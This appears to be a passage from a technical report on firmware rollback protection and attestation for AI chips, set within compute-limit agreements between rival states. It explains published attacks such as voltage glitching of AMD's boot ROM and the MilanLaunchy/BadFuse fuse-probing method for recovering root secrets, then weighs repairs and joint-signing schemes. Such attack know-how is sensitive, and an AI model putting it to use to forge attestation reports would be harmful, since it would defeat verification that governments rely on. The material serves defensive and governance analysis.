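How long a verifier should wait before raising its minimum version depends on how fast owners install fixes. Suppose a fix comes out for 10,000 chips, and the number of unpatched chips halves every 30 days in a fast fleet and every 90 days in a slow one. The table shows how many chips the verifier rejects on the day it raises the minimum.

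| Grace period | Rejected in the fast fleet | Rejected in the slow fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 (100%) | 10,000 (100%) |
| 30 days | 5,000 (50%) | 7,937 (79%) |
| 90 days | 1,250 (12.5%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| 180 days | 156 (1.6%) | 2,500 (25%) |
| 365 days | 2 (0.02%) | 601 (6%) |

If the owners are honest, the same figures give the share of chips an outside attacker could still exploit just before the minimum rises. With a 90-day period, that is 12.5% of the fast fleet and half of the slow one. Those chips still have the flaw afterwards, but the verifier no longer relies on them.

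Unless the chips refuse the old release, a hostile owner can reinstall it on patched machines, so all 10,000 chips remain exploitable until the grace period ends. Extending the period from 180 days to Intel's 12 months is a poor trade for the fast fleet, because it would save 154 chips from rejection but give a hostile owner another 185 days with every chip. The case for a longer period is stronger for the slow fleet, where the extra time would save 1,899 chips, but it would be better to find out why patching is slow.

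The right grace period also depends on the kind of flaw. If the flaw only lets an attacker crash the chip, a long grace period does little harm. If it exposes the signing key, a verifier that handles valuable secrets should require the fix at once, despite the disruption.

A verifier can reduce the danger by recording the highest version that each chip has reported and rejecting anything lower from that chip. On day 90, a hostile owner of the fast fleet could then use the flawed release on 1,250 chips instead of 10,000. The owner can get around this rule by leaving chips unpatched on purpose, and the rule doesn't work with cloud companies' keys, which do not identify the chip.

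### Old policy files and sites without a network

A verifier with a strict policy can still accept old firmware if its copy of the maker's files is out of date. Intel's files commonly expire after 30 days. If a verifier downloads one on 9 February 2026, the day before Intel discloses new flaws, the file stays valid until 11 March, and machines without the fixes pass until then.

Intel suggests this delay as one way to create a grace period. It works for an operator that runs the cache for its own machines, but it gives every customer the same period. Intel's verification library also has a more flexible option. It reports that a file has expired and lets the caller ignore the warning, but a verifier that always does so will accept rules of any age.

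Revocation lists become outdated in the same way. In November 2025 Intel updated its lists to block forged reports from TEE.fail, an academic attack that had obtained a genuine attestation key. The researchers' bot came with a sample verification tool that contained an older list, and Intel warned that this tool would still accept the forged reports. Intel told verifiers to use lists dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November.

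A cache can also keep the maker's mistakes in use after they are corrected. When Intel corrected the May 2025 rules, which had set requirements too high for some processors, Scott_R_Intel told customers in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* to refresh any caches they had. Until they did, they could keep giving a lower rating to machines that had the required fix.

Revocation is harder to check at a site that is cut off from the internet. NVIDIA's check can run on a local verifier, but according to Intel's documentation for Trust Authority, this verifier still depends on NVIDIA for manifests and revocation answers. The site can bring in manifests on a disk, but it cannot easily do the same with revocation answers, because the verifier puts a fresh random number in each request and requires the answer to include it. This prevents an attacker from replaying a "good" answer from before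 the revocation, but also prevents the site from using a stored one.

The site could connect the verifier to NVIDIA's revocation service through a gateway that passes nothing else. If that is unacceptable, the site has to drop the freshness test and rely on revocation answers that somebody brings in from outside. The verifier should then set a maximum age for those answers, such as a week, and stop accepting chips when the next delivery is late. NVIDIA's manifest service doesn't specify how long to keep a file, so the verifier needs its own limit for those files too.

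The verifier should also record the highest evaluation number it has seen and reject files with a lower one. Otherwise, an owner who delivers the files could supply an earlier set. It also needs a clock that the owner cannot change, because setting the date back makes an expired file valid again.

### Version numbers that mislead

A verifier can check the wrong version number even with current files. AMD-SB-3019, a February 2025 bulletin, concerns a flaw in how AMD's processors checked microcode signatures. The flaw let a host administrator load malicious microcode and defeat the protection of customers' virtual machines. AMD fixed it with new microcode and also issued new SNP firmware so that attestation reports would show the fix. The SNP firmware's SVN became 24 on Milan and 23 on Genoa.

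A machine with the new microcode but the old SNP firmware could be safe, but its report would not show the fix until the operator installed new startup firmware and restarted. The minimum versions also differ by product, so a verifier that applied Milan's minimum of 24 to Genoa would reject repaired machines. The first two generations of EPYC also needed new microcode, but they do not have SEV-SNP, so no SNP report can show whether a host has installed it.

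AMD-SB-3033 shows the opposite problem, because its fix leaves an important version number unchanged. Published on 11 August 2026 as AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), it describes how someone with physical access could run their own code on the security processor. AMD considers physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protection and offers the update as an extra precaution. It had released the fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025, so for about eight months verifiers had no public reason to require them.

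On Milan, the update did not change the bootloader's SVN. AMD instead directs verifiers to bit 5 of the platform information in the report, and lists the same bit for Genoa and Turin. Verification software may not check that bit. Glaze's draft from August 2024, for example, defines only bits 0 to 4, so a tool that follows it would ignore bit 5.

The bit is also weaker evidence than a higher SVN would have been, because it is only a value the firmware writes into the report. If an attacker used the flaw to take over Milan's bootloader, they could read the secret value for that bootloader's SVN. The patched bootloader has the same SVN and receives the same value, so the attacker could compute the patched machine's signing key and sign a report with bit 5 set. Raising the SNP firmware's SVN would not help, since the keys for every SNP version can be derived from the bootloader's value. A verifier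 can therefore use bit 5 to find machines that honest owners have yet to update, but not to detect an owner who has already used the flaw in this way.

Advisory lists can also be unreliable. Intel's verification library sometimes omitted advisories about the TDX module, although it still returned the correct status and date. A policy that rejected machines based only on specific advisories could therefore have accepted a machine with a flaw covered by an omitted advisory. Intel fixed the library in version 1.24, in late 2025. An August 2026 advisory that appears to describe the same fault lists versions 1.14 to 1.23 as affected (Intel, 2026).

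Untampered chips can also fail the check. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper processors by burning fuses that permanently switch off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the measurements in the attestation report, and drivers before 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate. The verifier then finds a mismatch, as it would after tampering. NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions and recommends upgrading to 550.127.05 or later.

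NVIDIA also suggests that customers show the advisory to their security teams to explain such failures. That is reasonable inside one company, but a hostile owner could give the same explanation for altered firmware. The verifier can test the explanation by refusing the chip until the owner installs a newer driver, then repeating the check. If the memory repair caused the mismatch, the chip will pass.

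## Attacks on the fuses and the root secret

Two research teams have recovered the root secret from AMD's Milan processors. The 2021 attack needed physical access and about $42 of equipment, while the 2026 attack needed only software. Both teams could then sign attestation reports for any firmware version, so a verifier could not have protected itself by raising the minimum firmware version it accepts.

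### Making the boot ROM accept the wrong key

A processor works reliably only within a certain range of supply voltages. If the voltage dips briefly, the processor may skip an instruction or get a comparison wrong, then continue as normal. Fault injection means causing such errors deliberately.

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Robert Buhren, who had co-written the 2019 study of EPYC, and three colleagues used a voltage dip to defeat a single hash comparison. When an EPYC chip starts, its boot ROM reads a public key from the flash chip and compares the key's hash with a value stored in the ROM. If they match, the ROM uses the key to check the next piece of firmware. A well-timed dip made the ROM accept a key the researchers had created, so firmware they had signed with the matching private key passed the signature check.

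The attackers didn't need to know the ROM's code, because they could tell from activity on the motherboard when the ROM was checking the key and whether an attempt had worked. They used a microcontroller costing about $30, wired to the motherboard to control the processor's supply voltage, and a flash programmer costing about $12.

Each type of processor needed a dip of a particular depth at a particular moment. Narrowing down these two settings by hand took about half an hour, and an automated search then produced a first success in less than six hours. The table shows the results with the final settings.

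| Processor | Generation | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7281 | Zen 1 (Naples) | 36 | 18,309 | 0.197% |
| EPYC 7272 | Zen 2 (Rome) | 6 | 3,467 | 0.173% |
| EPYC 72F3 | Zen 3 (Milan) | 6 | 4,653 | 0.129% |

These rates are low, but a failed attempt meant only a restart and a delay of about three seconds. The paper gives an average wait of 13.5 minutes on Naples and 46.5 minutes on Milan. The figures in the table work out to about 27 and 41 minutes, so the averages are rough, and the successes were unevenly spread over time. The chip did not stop the researchers from trying again, and over the whole study they made 486,695 attempts on the Milan processor, equivalent to almost 18 days of continuous testing.

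The three processors cover every EPYC generation that supported encrypted virtual machines at the time. According to the conference slides for *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, AMD's Ryzen desktop processors are also affected.

### Why one success was enough

AMD's hash chain is secure only if AMD alone can sign the SVN in the firmware's header. Once the boot ROM had accepted the researchers' key, they could sign any header. They gave their firmware an SVN of 255, the highest possible, so the ROM hashed the root secret zero times and returned the value at the top of the chain.

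The researchers used that value to compute the Milan chip's signing keys for every possible combination of firmware versions. To prove the keys were genuine, they signed the title of their paper and published the signatures, which anyone can check against public keys from AMD's servers.

An attacker with these keys needs no further physical access. They could buy an EPYC processor, extract its secret at home, and use the keys to sign reports for a machine in someone else's data centre. A verifier that accepts any genuine AMD chip would accept those reports, but one that requires a particular chip would reject them unless the attacker had extracted that chip's secret. The equipment is reusable, so attacking each additional chip mostly takes a few hours of work.

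A dishonest host could also leave the microcontroller inside the server, since it fits in an ordinary case. The microcontroller would repeat the attack at each start and load altered firmware that reads customers' memory. Attestation would still succeed because the hash of a customer's virtual machine would stay the same, although the server would take longer to start.

AMD acknowledged the findings in 2021 but made no official statement about the attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the company plans no mitigation for a later attack that needs access to the motherboard, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. This policy does not help a verifier whose adversary owns the building where the machine is kept.

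The same weakness also undermines minimum versions stored in a firmware TPM. Many AMD computers run their TPM as firmware on the security processor instead of using a separate chip. *faulTPM* (2023) used voltage faults to extract a secret unique to the processor, then derived from it the keys that encrypt and authenticate the TPM's stored data. With those keys, everything in the TPM could be recovered by reading the flash. An attacker with both keys could presumably also write altered data back, including a lower value for a counter that should only increase.

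### Misreading and reading the fuses of other chips

A burned fuse is permanent, but a fault can interfere with how the chip reads it. The RP2350, a small microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, stores its security settings in one-time-programmable memory and reads them early in each reset. Raspberry Pi offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from this memory, then extended the contest and doubled the prize to $20,000 when nobody had won by the first deadline. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company then received four valid entries, all of which needed physical access. Aedan Cullen's entry attacked the stage at which the chip reads its settings.

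The RP2350 had dedicated defences against fault injection. *Security through Transparency*, a research paper on the contest, describes five attacks that still broke its secure boot, using voltage dips, electromagnetic pulses and lasers. Some re-enabled processor cores and debugging ports that the settings had disabled. An attacker might defeat a minimum version in a similar way, by making the boot ROM read a 1 when the fuses hold a 2. The fuses would not change, so a later inspection would find the correct value.

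In one of the laser attacks, the RP2350 verified a genuine firmware image in one place and then started the attacker's image from another. The result resembles that of the Espressif flaw, but a laser caused the error here instead of a bug in the code. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that the entrant built the laser system from scratch and that such systems now cost less than €1,000.

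An attacker can also read the bits directly. The RP2350 uses antifuses, which start out insulating and become conductive when the chip programs them. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) showed that a focused ion beam can reveal their contents, although manufacturers have long described antifuses as high-security memory. As the beam scans the opened chip, conductive structures look brighter or darker than insulated ones because they hold charge differently.

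IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025) estimates that someone with a focused ion beam and the equipment to strip down a chip could read its contents in "a matter of days". The chip may not survive, but a forger doesn't need it, because any computer can sign with the extracted key. An AI accelerator has much smaller features than the 40-nanometre RP2350, so its bits may be harder to read.

None of these attacks turned a burned bit back to 0. They either read the bits or caused the chip to act on the wrong value. The 2026 attack on Milan did change the fuses, but only from 0 to 1, the direction the hardware allows.

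### MilanLaunchy: running old firmware on a patched chip

Shen and Qin's attack has two parts. MilanLaunchy runs the attacker's own code on the security processor, and BadFuse then uses that access to recover the root secret.

Shen and Qin searched AMD's old security bulletins for a vulnerability to exploit. One bulletin, from November 2021, mentioned a flaw in how Milan decrypts its firmware but gave no technical details, and nobody had shown publicly whether an attacker could use it. They worked out the cause by analysing the firmware.

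AMD encrypted Milan's early firmware and signed the encrypted file. The boot ROM checked the signature, decrypted the file and ran the result without checking that the decrypted code was what AMD had written. The decryption key also came from flash. The ROM authenticated that key with a secret shared by every Milan chip, so anyone who extracted the secret from one chip could substitute a different decryption key on any of them. This would change the code the chip ran without changing the signed file.

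Most wrong keys turn the firmware into useless data. The researchers needed only a very small part of that data to have the values they wanted, and finding a suitable key took a few minutes on average. The ROM also failed to erase firmware it had rejected, which gave them a place to put their own code.

They tested the attack on EPYC 7413 processors and rewrote the flash through the motherboard's management controller, which administrators commonly use for remote maintenance. The server then started Linux normally, and the researchers could load more code onto the security processor and read its output from ordinary memory, without probes or extra hardware.

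MilanLaunchy alone would not have let the machine pass as a patched one. AMD released its fix in MilanPI 1.0.0.3, a package of startup firmware for these processors. According to Shen and Qin, AMD stopped encrypting the firmware in that release and raised the bootloader's SVN. Because of the hash chain, an attacker who runs the old bootloader can get keys only for its old SVN, so a verifier that required the newer SVN would have rejected the machine.

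### BadFuse: a secret that firmware could write but not read

The boot ROM locks the root secret against reading until the power goes off. Shen and Qin tried to read the secret and got only zeros, which confirmed that the lock works.

The lock did not cover writing, which goes through a separate part of the fuse hardware. A server manufacturer can permanently restrict a processor to startup software that the manufacturer has signed, and Milan's bootloader burns the fuses that record this choice. The researchers found that the same bootloader function could also burn other fuses, including those that hold the root secret.

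Burning more fuses in a version counter can only raise the minimum firmware version, which may disable the chip but cannot make it accept older firmware. If the fuses store a secret, however, an attacker can learn something about it from the effect of each write.

Suppose the secret has only four bits, 1010, and the attacker can burn any of them, restart the chip, and see whether its attestation key changes.

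| Bit the attacker burns | Fuses before | Fuses after | Does the key change? | Original bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1010 | 1010 | No | 1 |
| Second | 1010 | 1110 | Yes | 0 |
| Third | 1110 | 1110 | No | 1 |
| Fourth | 1110 | 1111 | Yes | 0 |

If the key stays the same, the bit was already 1, and if it changes, the bit was 0. By the end the fuses hold 1111, but the attacker has learned, without reading them, that they originally held 1010.

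Milan's real secret occupies 256 fuses. Guessing it all at once would mean searching 2^256 possibilities, but testing each bit separately takes only 256 server restarts. If each restart took five minutes, the attack would take about 21 hours.

The method works because the hardware can burn one bit at a time, burning a bit twice does no damage, and AMD left the secret's error checks switched off. The design provides five check bits for every eight bits of the secret, plus a checksum. If these had been active, the ROM should have detected a mismatch after a number of changes and stopped the chip from starting.

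This method destroys the chip's own copy of the secret. If AMD calculates its certificates from the original value, genuine reports from that chip would no longer match them. But the attacker has the original and can keep signing with it on another computer.

Shen and Qin found a second method, which replaces AMD's public key. Milan has an undocumented feature that lets fuses hold the hash of a custom public key. If those fuses are not all zero, the boot ROM verifies firmware with the custom key instead of AMD's. An attacker can burn in the hash of their own key, sign firmware with an SVN of 255, and receive the top of the hash chain from the ROM. This gives the same result as the 2021 voltage attack, but the ROM works correctly throughout, checking the firmware against the attacker's unauthorized key.

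Either method alone is enough to forge reports for any version. The costs of the published attacks on stored secrets compare as follows.

| Attack | Tested on | Equipment | Time per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage faults | EPYC Zen 1 to Zen 3 | About $42, reusable | Several hours, including setup |
| Reading antifuses with an ion beam | RP2350 | A semiconductor laboratory | Days |
| BadFuse, bit by bit | EPYC Milan | None | 256 restarts |

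### Two accounts of the same chip

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. AMD first planned to let them publish MilanLaunchy on 24 February, then asked them to wait until 12 May because the flaw also affected some of its Threadripper PRO workstation processors.

On that date AMD published *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), security brief AMD-SB-3045. It describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021, and states that the attack is "not possible on modern firmware starting with MilanPI 1.0.0.3". The brief does not mention BadFuse. AMD had answered the BadFuse report on 29 April, in a reply that Shen and Qin reproduce. According to the reply, an internal expert believed that no action was necessary because the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

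Shen and Qin, by contrast, write that the flaw "remains permanently exploitable". Nobody can change the boot ROM, which sets no minimum bootloader version.

AMD's statement is about the firmware, and the researchers' is about the chip. On a Milan server running a 2026 release, an attacker cannot use MilanLaunchy against that release, because AMD no longer encrypts it and the chip has nothing to decrypt wrongly. But the owner can write a release from before the fix to the flash and restart the server. The boot ROM has not changed since the chip left the factory, so it accepts the old signature and decrypts the old file with the same flaw. The new firmware cannot prevent this because it is no longer running. Committing the new firmware with SNP_COMMIT beforehand would not have helped, since on Milan this records a minimum for the bootloader but does not enforce it.

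AMD's statement is therefore accurate for an operator who keeps control of the flash and installs updates, but it does not reassure a verifier who distrusts the operator. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from an untrusted operator, and such an operator can rewrite the flash through the management controller without opening the server.

AMD's reply about BadFuse is harder to defend. Versioned keys exist because attackers may run old, flawed firmware, so having to do so first is not much of an obstacle to BadFuse. The 2021 fix also depended on those keys, because it left the old firmware usable and relied on the hash chain to limit the damage. BadFuse defeats that protection, so AMD cannot dismiss BadFuse for needing MilanLaunchy while treating MilanLaunchy as contained.

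If the chip's owner is hostile, a Milan report no longer proves to a verifier which firmware the chip is running, or even that the report came from the chip. Requiring the latest SVN does not help, because the owner can also sign reports as that version.

MilanLaunchy also threatens owners who don't use attestation. Someone who handles a computer before delivery could use it to install hidden code on the security processor, even if the manufacturer has restricted the machine to its own startup software. The affected Threadripper PRO chips have the same boot ROM but no versioned keys, so no attestation report would reveal the old firmware. AMD lists no fixed release for these chips and recommends controls that prevent unauthorised changes to the flash. Shen and Qin suggest rewriting the flash with an official image, which removes any code an attacker has placed there.

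### What is known of later EPYC chips

MilanLaunchy does not work on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations, according to Shen and Qin's comparison of firmware files. The signature on these chips still covers the encrypted file, but the signed header also contains a hash of the decrypted firmware. If an attacker substitutes a different key, the decrypted firmware no longer matches that hash and the chip rejects it. Zen 1 was safe because its signature covered the decrypted firmware itself.

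Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, and it is unknown whether it would work on the later chips. AMD has not said publicly whether newer fuse controllers restrict writing. An attacker would first need another way to run code on the security processor. AMD disclosed one such flaw in AMD-SB-3033, which affects Milan, Genoa and Turin but requires physical access. In a May bulletin, AMD (2026) describes a missing lock on certain registers in EPYC processors. An administrator could exploit it to reach the chip's internal management network and possibly run code on the security processor. On Milan, the security processor uses that network to reach the fuses.

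AMD has fixed both flaws in newer firmware. The fixes prevent a later BadFuse attack only if the chip rejects the older releases, or if its fuse controller blocks fuse writes regardless of which firmware is running. An auditor should therefore ask AMD about the fuse controller as well as the firmware.

The voltage attack is no better documented on these generations. The 2021 slides suggested that future processors might include defences, and Shen and Qin's review of earlier work mentions key extraction by voltage faults only on Zen 1 to Zen 3. AMD may have fixed the weakness, or it may be that nobody has published a successful attempt.

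Some attacks forge reports without any downgrade or access to the root secret. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that uses only software to misdirect memory traffic inside an EPYC chip as it starts, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) achieves a similar result in a different way. TEE.fail and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) instead attached hardware to the server's memory. TEE.fail obtained an Intel attestation key, and *DDRop* forged reports on Intel's TDX.

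### Repairs, and which chips can have them

The proposed repairs either stop an attacker from running code on the security processor or limit what the attacker can learn by running it. Most need a new boot ROM or new circuits.

| Repair | What it would hinder | Can chips already sold receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that detect voltage dips | Voltage faults | No |
| Repeated checks in the boot ROM | Faults of all kinds | No |
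| Keys that depend on the firmware's code | Unauthorised firmware with a false SVN | No |
| Keys that depend on the public key the ROM accepts | Replacing AMD's public key | No |
| Removing the custom public key feature | BadFuse's second method | No, though revocation fuses might disable it |
| A write lock on the secret's fuses | BadFuse's bit-by-bit method | Only if the hardware already has one |
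| Error checks on the secret | BadFuse's bit-by-bit method | Possibly |

Preventing faults altogether is difficult. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* considers encrypting or authenticating the processor's messages to its voltage regulator, but an attacker could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator inside the processor would prevent that, but electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without any wires. The paper describes a more promising design, patented by NVIDIA, in which parts of a chip with separate power supplies monitor one another's voltage. This design could still miss a voltage dip with an unusual shape, and the patent doesn't show that NVIDIA has put the circuit in its AI chips.

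Better ROM code would make fault attacks less likely to succeed. It could check the same condition twice, confirm that each loop has finished, and represent "accept" and "reject" by values that differ in many bits, so that a single error cannot turn one into the other. These measures would slow the chip's startup slightly and lower the attacker's odds, though not to zero. The reduction would have to be large, because the researchers could make more than 1,100 attempts an hour. Cutting the success rate on Milan a hundredfold would raise the average wait for a success from about 41 minutes to almost three days.

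Deriving keys from the code itself, as DICE does, defeats the use of a false version number, because the attacker would receive a key that matches only their own code, not any AMD release. This would have blocked both the route that Buhren and his colleagues used in 2021 and the custom public key method.

Mixing the accepted public key into the calculation would be a smaller change. Firmware signed by the attacker would then result in different keys, while AMD's own releases could still share a key when their SVNs match.

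Neither of these changes would stop the bit-by-bit method. Burning a bit of the root secret would still change the key derived from it, whatever the other inputs were, so the attacker could tell a 0 from a 1. Stopping this method requires a lock on writing or a check that detects altered bits.

Shen and Qin could not tell whether Milan lacks a write lock or has one that AMD left switched off. If one exists, a firmware update could turn it on, but the owner could then reinstall a bootloader that leaves it off. The lock would stop a hostile owner only if a fuse or the boot ROM activated it at every boot.

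The error checks are more promising, since Milan has fuses that switch them on permanently. But the check bits have to match each chip's own secret, and no updatable firmware can read that secret to calculate them. If AMD did not burn the right check bits at the factory, it would have to calculate them from its records and supply them chip by chip. The fuse map also lists bits that revoke the custom public key. Burning these might close that route, although Shen and Qin do not propose it and nobody has shown that it works.

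Such repairs would make an honest owner who applied them somewhat safer, but a hostile owner could decline them or extract the secret before applying them. In the second case, the chip would pass any test of its new protections while the owner kept a copy of the secret, which no repair can change.

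## Keeping a rival state's chips patched under an agreement

Suppose two rival states agree to limit how much computing power either may use to train an AI model. Each keeps its own chips and checks the other's through attestation reports. A state that can bring back the flawed version 3 of the attestation firmware can read the signing keys and use them to sign reports that its chips are idle while they train a model far over the limit. Each state is both a chip owner that may gain from keeping the flaw and the verifier of its rival's chips.

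Several proposals for governing AI hardware depend on preventing firmware downgrades. In Petrie's 2024 design, an AI chip stops working without a regulator's licence, and an owner could evade this restriction by installing firmware that predates the licence check. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, sketches a security module that blocks a chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and up to date. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes a tamper-protected processor beside each AI chip to enforce rules that several governments have agreed on. Those governments would jointly sign regular updates to its firmware.

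How hard an owner will try to get around such measures depends partly on whether it minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish covertly adversarial owners, who will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, from openly adversarial ones, who don't care. A state that cheats while staying in an agreement is covertly adversarial, because the other side would stop restraining itself if it found out. Once the state decides to leave, it no longer has that reason to hide its cheating.

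### Flawed releases a chip has never run

A chip with a low minimum version is exposed to later mistakes as well as earlier ones. Suppose the maker then releases version 6, with SVN 3, which introduces a flaw that exposes the signing key. Version 7, with SVN 4, fixes the flaw.

| Last release committed | Minimum SVN | Version 3 (SVN 1, flawed) | Version 6 (SVN 3, flawed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Starts | Starts |
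| Version 4 | 2 | Refused | Starts |
| Version 7 | 4 | Refused | Refused |

An owner who committed version 4 dealt with the flaw in version 3 and may never have installed version 6. But the owner can install version 6 at any time, and the chip will treat it as an ordinary upgrade because its SVN of 3 is above the minimum of 2. Petrie writes that a flawed release "could be exploited indefinitely by chips that were last updated before that release". A state could keep a stock of chips in a warehouse for this purpose, because they would accept every flawed release issued while they were in storage.

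Petrie recommends testing each release thoroughly before publishing it. If a flaw still gets through, the maker should fix it and tell owners to raise the minimum firmware version. A regulator could confirm that owners had done so if attestation reports included the stored minimum as well as the running version, as Petrie proposes.

### Five things to agree on

An agreement based on minimum versions would need at least these steps:

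1. The maker gives both states a list of every firmware file it has ever signed for the chip, with each file's hash, SVN and known flaws.
2. The states set a minimum SVN for each firmware component, and the owner commits every declared chip to it before the agreement takes effect.
3. Whenever the maker fixes a later flaw, the owner has a set number of days to commit the new release.
4. The owner proves each commit with a fresh attestation report that includes the stored minimum, and inspectors check a sample of chips in person.
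5. If the owner misses a deadline, it faces a consequence that the states agreed in advance.

The list has to include test builds, debugging builds, recovery images and special releases for single customers. If the maker left off a debugging build with SVN 9 that lets the host read protected memory, that build would run on every chip with a minimum of 9 or lower. An owner who had a copy would have no reason to report it. The maker could sign its firmware inside a sealed device that numbers every signature, so a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing file. This would not help with files the maker signed before it had such a device.

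The entry minimum must be higher than the SVN of every flawed file on the list. Some chips can't meet it, either because they have run out of fuses or because, like AMD's Milan, they record a minimum for some components without enforcing it. Committing also does not secure a chip whose root secret has leaked. The states would have to retire such chips or monitor them in other ways.

The deadline has to allow time to test the release without leaving the flaw open for too long, but here the potential attacker already has every chip. Its engineers can work out the flaw from the new release and extract keys from all the chips before committing any of them to the new version. If keys are versioned, the stolen keys cannot sign as the new version, but they can still sign as the old one. The verifier should therefore stop relying on reports signed as the old version as soon as the owner receives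 the fix, even if the deadline is weeks away.

On the 49-day timetable used earlier for an ordinary operator, the verifier would have up to seven weeks without reliable reports from chips still waiting for the patch, and would need other evidence for that period. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, suggests monitoring power use, heat and sound in the data centre alongside the digital checks. The states might also agree on a much shorter deadline for flaws that expose signing keys.

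### Who controls the signing key

These steps work only if the maker signs firmware honestly. Fuses can keep an owner from loading old signed files, but anyone who can sign new files can get around them. A maker, acting by choice or on a government's orders, could copy version 3 with the flaw still in it, label the copy SVN 100 and sign it. Every chip with a minimum SVN of 100 or lower would accept the copy. With AMD's versioned keys, an owner could also use the copy to sign reports for any version up to SVN 100.

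If the chip maker is in the owner's country, the verifier has reason to fear a secret firmware build that forges attestation reports. The owner has reason to fear a maker in the verifier's country, because a compulsory update could spy on its work or disable its chips in a crisis. Committing the update to the anti-rollback fuses increases the owner's risk, since the owner can no longer return to firmware it trusted.

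Harack and colleagues describe a similar fear over nuclear weapons. The United States considered sharing technology that would help Pakistan secure its arsenal. The Pakistani government worried that the technology might also let the United States stop it from using its weapons, and no method available at the time could show whether this was true.

The danger could also come from someone other than a government. Petrie notes that an attacker could steal the maker's signing key or get an employee to introduce a back door.

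#### Joint signing

An agreement could require several parties to approve each firmware release. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes options for who sets a chip's rules, from the owner alone to a quorum of states. The choice affects who can release a harmful build and who can block a fix.

| Who must sign | What a state needs to release a harmful build | What a state needs to block a fix |
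|---|---|---|
| The maker | Control of the maker | Control of the maker |
| Either of two states | Its own key | Control of both keys |
| Both states | Control of both keys | Its own key |
| Any three of five parties | Control of three keys | Control of three keys |

Requiring both states to sign gives the owner a veto over every patch, and an owner that was exploiting a flaw could raise objections to the fix for months. A three-of-five rule avoids this veto if the two rivals hold one key each and three independent parties hold the others, since each rival would then need two of those parties on its side. Requiring all five signatures would be fragile. In discussing chip licences, Harack and colleagues point out that destroying any one of five required keys would prevent anyone from issuing another licence.

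Joint signing is also hard to add to chips already in use. Their boot ROM checks signatures against the maker's public key. The matching private key can be split cryptographically into shares, so that several holders together produce one ordinary signature and the ROM needs no change. But the maker once held the whole key and cannot prove that it kept no copy.

Whoever holds a chip's existing signing key can sign firmware with any security version number (SVN), so raising the minimum version would not block their firmware. The chip needs a new key that the parties create together, and a burned fuse that revokes the existing one. Some existing chips may have a spare key slot for this, while others would have to be replaced.

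There is little practical experience to draw on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and finds no prototype of a closely related one, which requires several parties to approve a large training run. Open questions include how to manage the keys and what to do when one party doesn't respond. Firmware signing is simpler in one respect, since it happens a few times a year and can wait a day for an answer.

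#### Public logs

The maker could also enter the hash of every build in a public log that nobody can erase. Both states could then see each release before any chip ran it. However, the log would not reveal a build that the maker signed but never entered, and nothing can prove that no such build exists.

The log is more useful if an unlisted build cannot pass a check. A new boot ROM could require proof of a log entry before it starts any firmware. A verifier can do something similar on chips that derive their keys from a hash of the code, as in the DICE standard, because an unlisted build would sign with a key the verifier doesn't recognize. This doesn't work with AMD's scheme, because builds with the same SVN share a key.

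#### Firmware that the other side can check

Firmware is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. The owner's engineers could read the source, compile it themselves and confirm that the result matches the release they have to install. There is some precedent for letting governments read source code. Microsoft and Huawei both let them do so in tightly controlled rooms, according to Harack and colleagues.

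A review can miss sabotage, since a deliberate flaw may look like an ordinary programming mistake. It also shows the source code to a state that might want to exploit it. If the owner's engineers found a genuine mistake, they could keep it secret and exploit it after the commit. Harack and colleagues suggest developing verification software either jointly, as American and Soviet teams did with nuclear verification, or in public with large rewards for finding flaws. Rewards would make it harder for a state to keep a flaw secret, because outsiders would be looking for it too.

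A chip could have a back door in its circuits even if its firmware were perfect. Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect tens of billions of transistors in a finished chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes moving the checks to a smaller processor with a public design. Inspectors could then compare scans of randomly chosen chips with that design. It also suggests running the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result.

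Reproducible firmware is the most practical of these measures for chips already in use. It addresses the owner's fear of sabotage, because the owner can examine what it installs. It does little about the verifier's fear that the owner will run a secret build, because the owner would never submit that build for review. To guard against secret builds, the verifier needs either a share in the signing key or chips whose attestation keys depend on the code.

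### How many chips to inspect

A verifier can request an attestation report from each of the 100,000 chips, since each report takes only moments. Confirming that the reports are true requires inspectors, who cannot test every chip by hand.

Suppose the owner has left 1% of the chips uncommitted. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being committed, so the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all committed is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A sample of 300 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one uncommitted chip. If only 0.1% are uncommitted, the inspectors need to sample about 3,000 chips for the same chance.

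Whether 0.1% matters depends on what those chips could do. The last column of the table shows how long the uncommitted chips would take to perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The times are based on each chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible working rate for an H100.

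| Uncommitted chips out of 100,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
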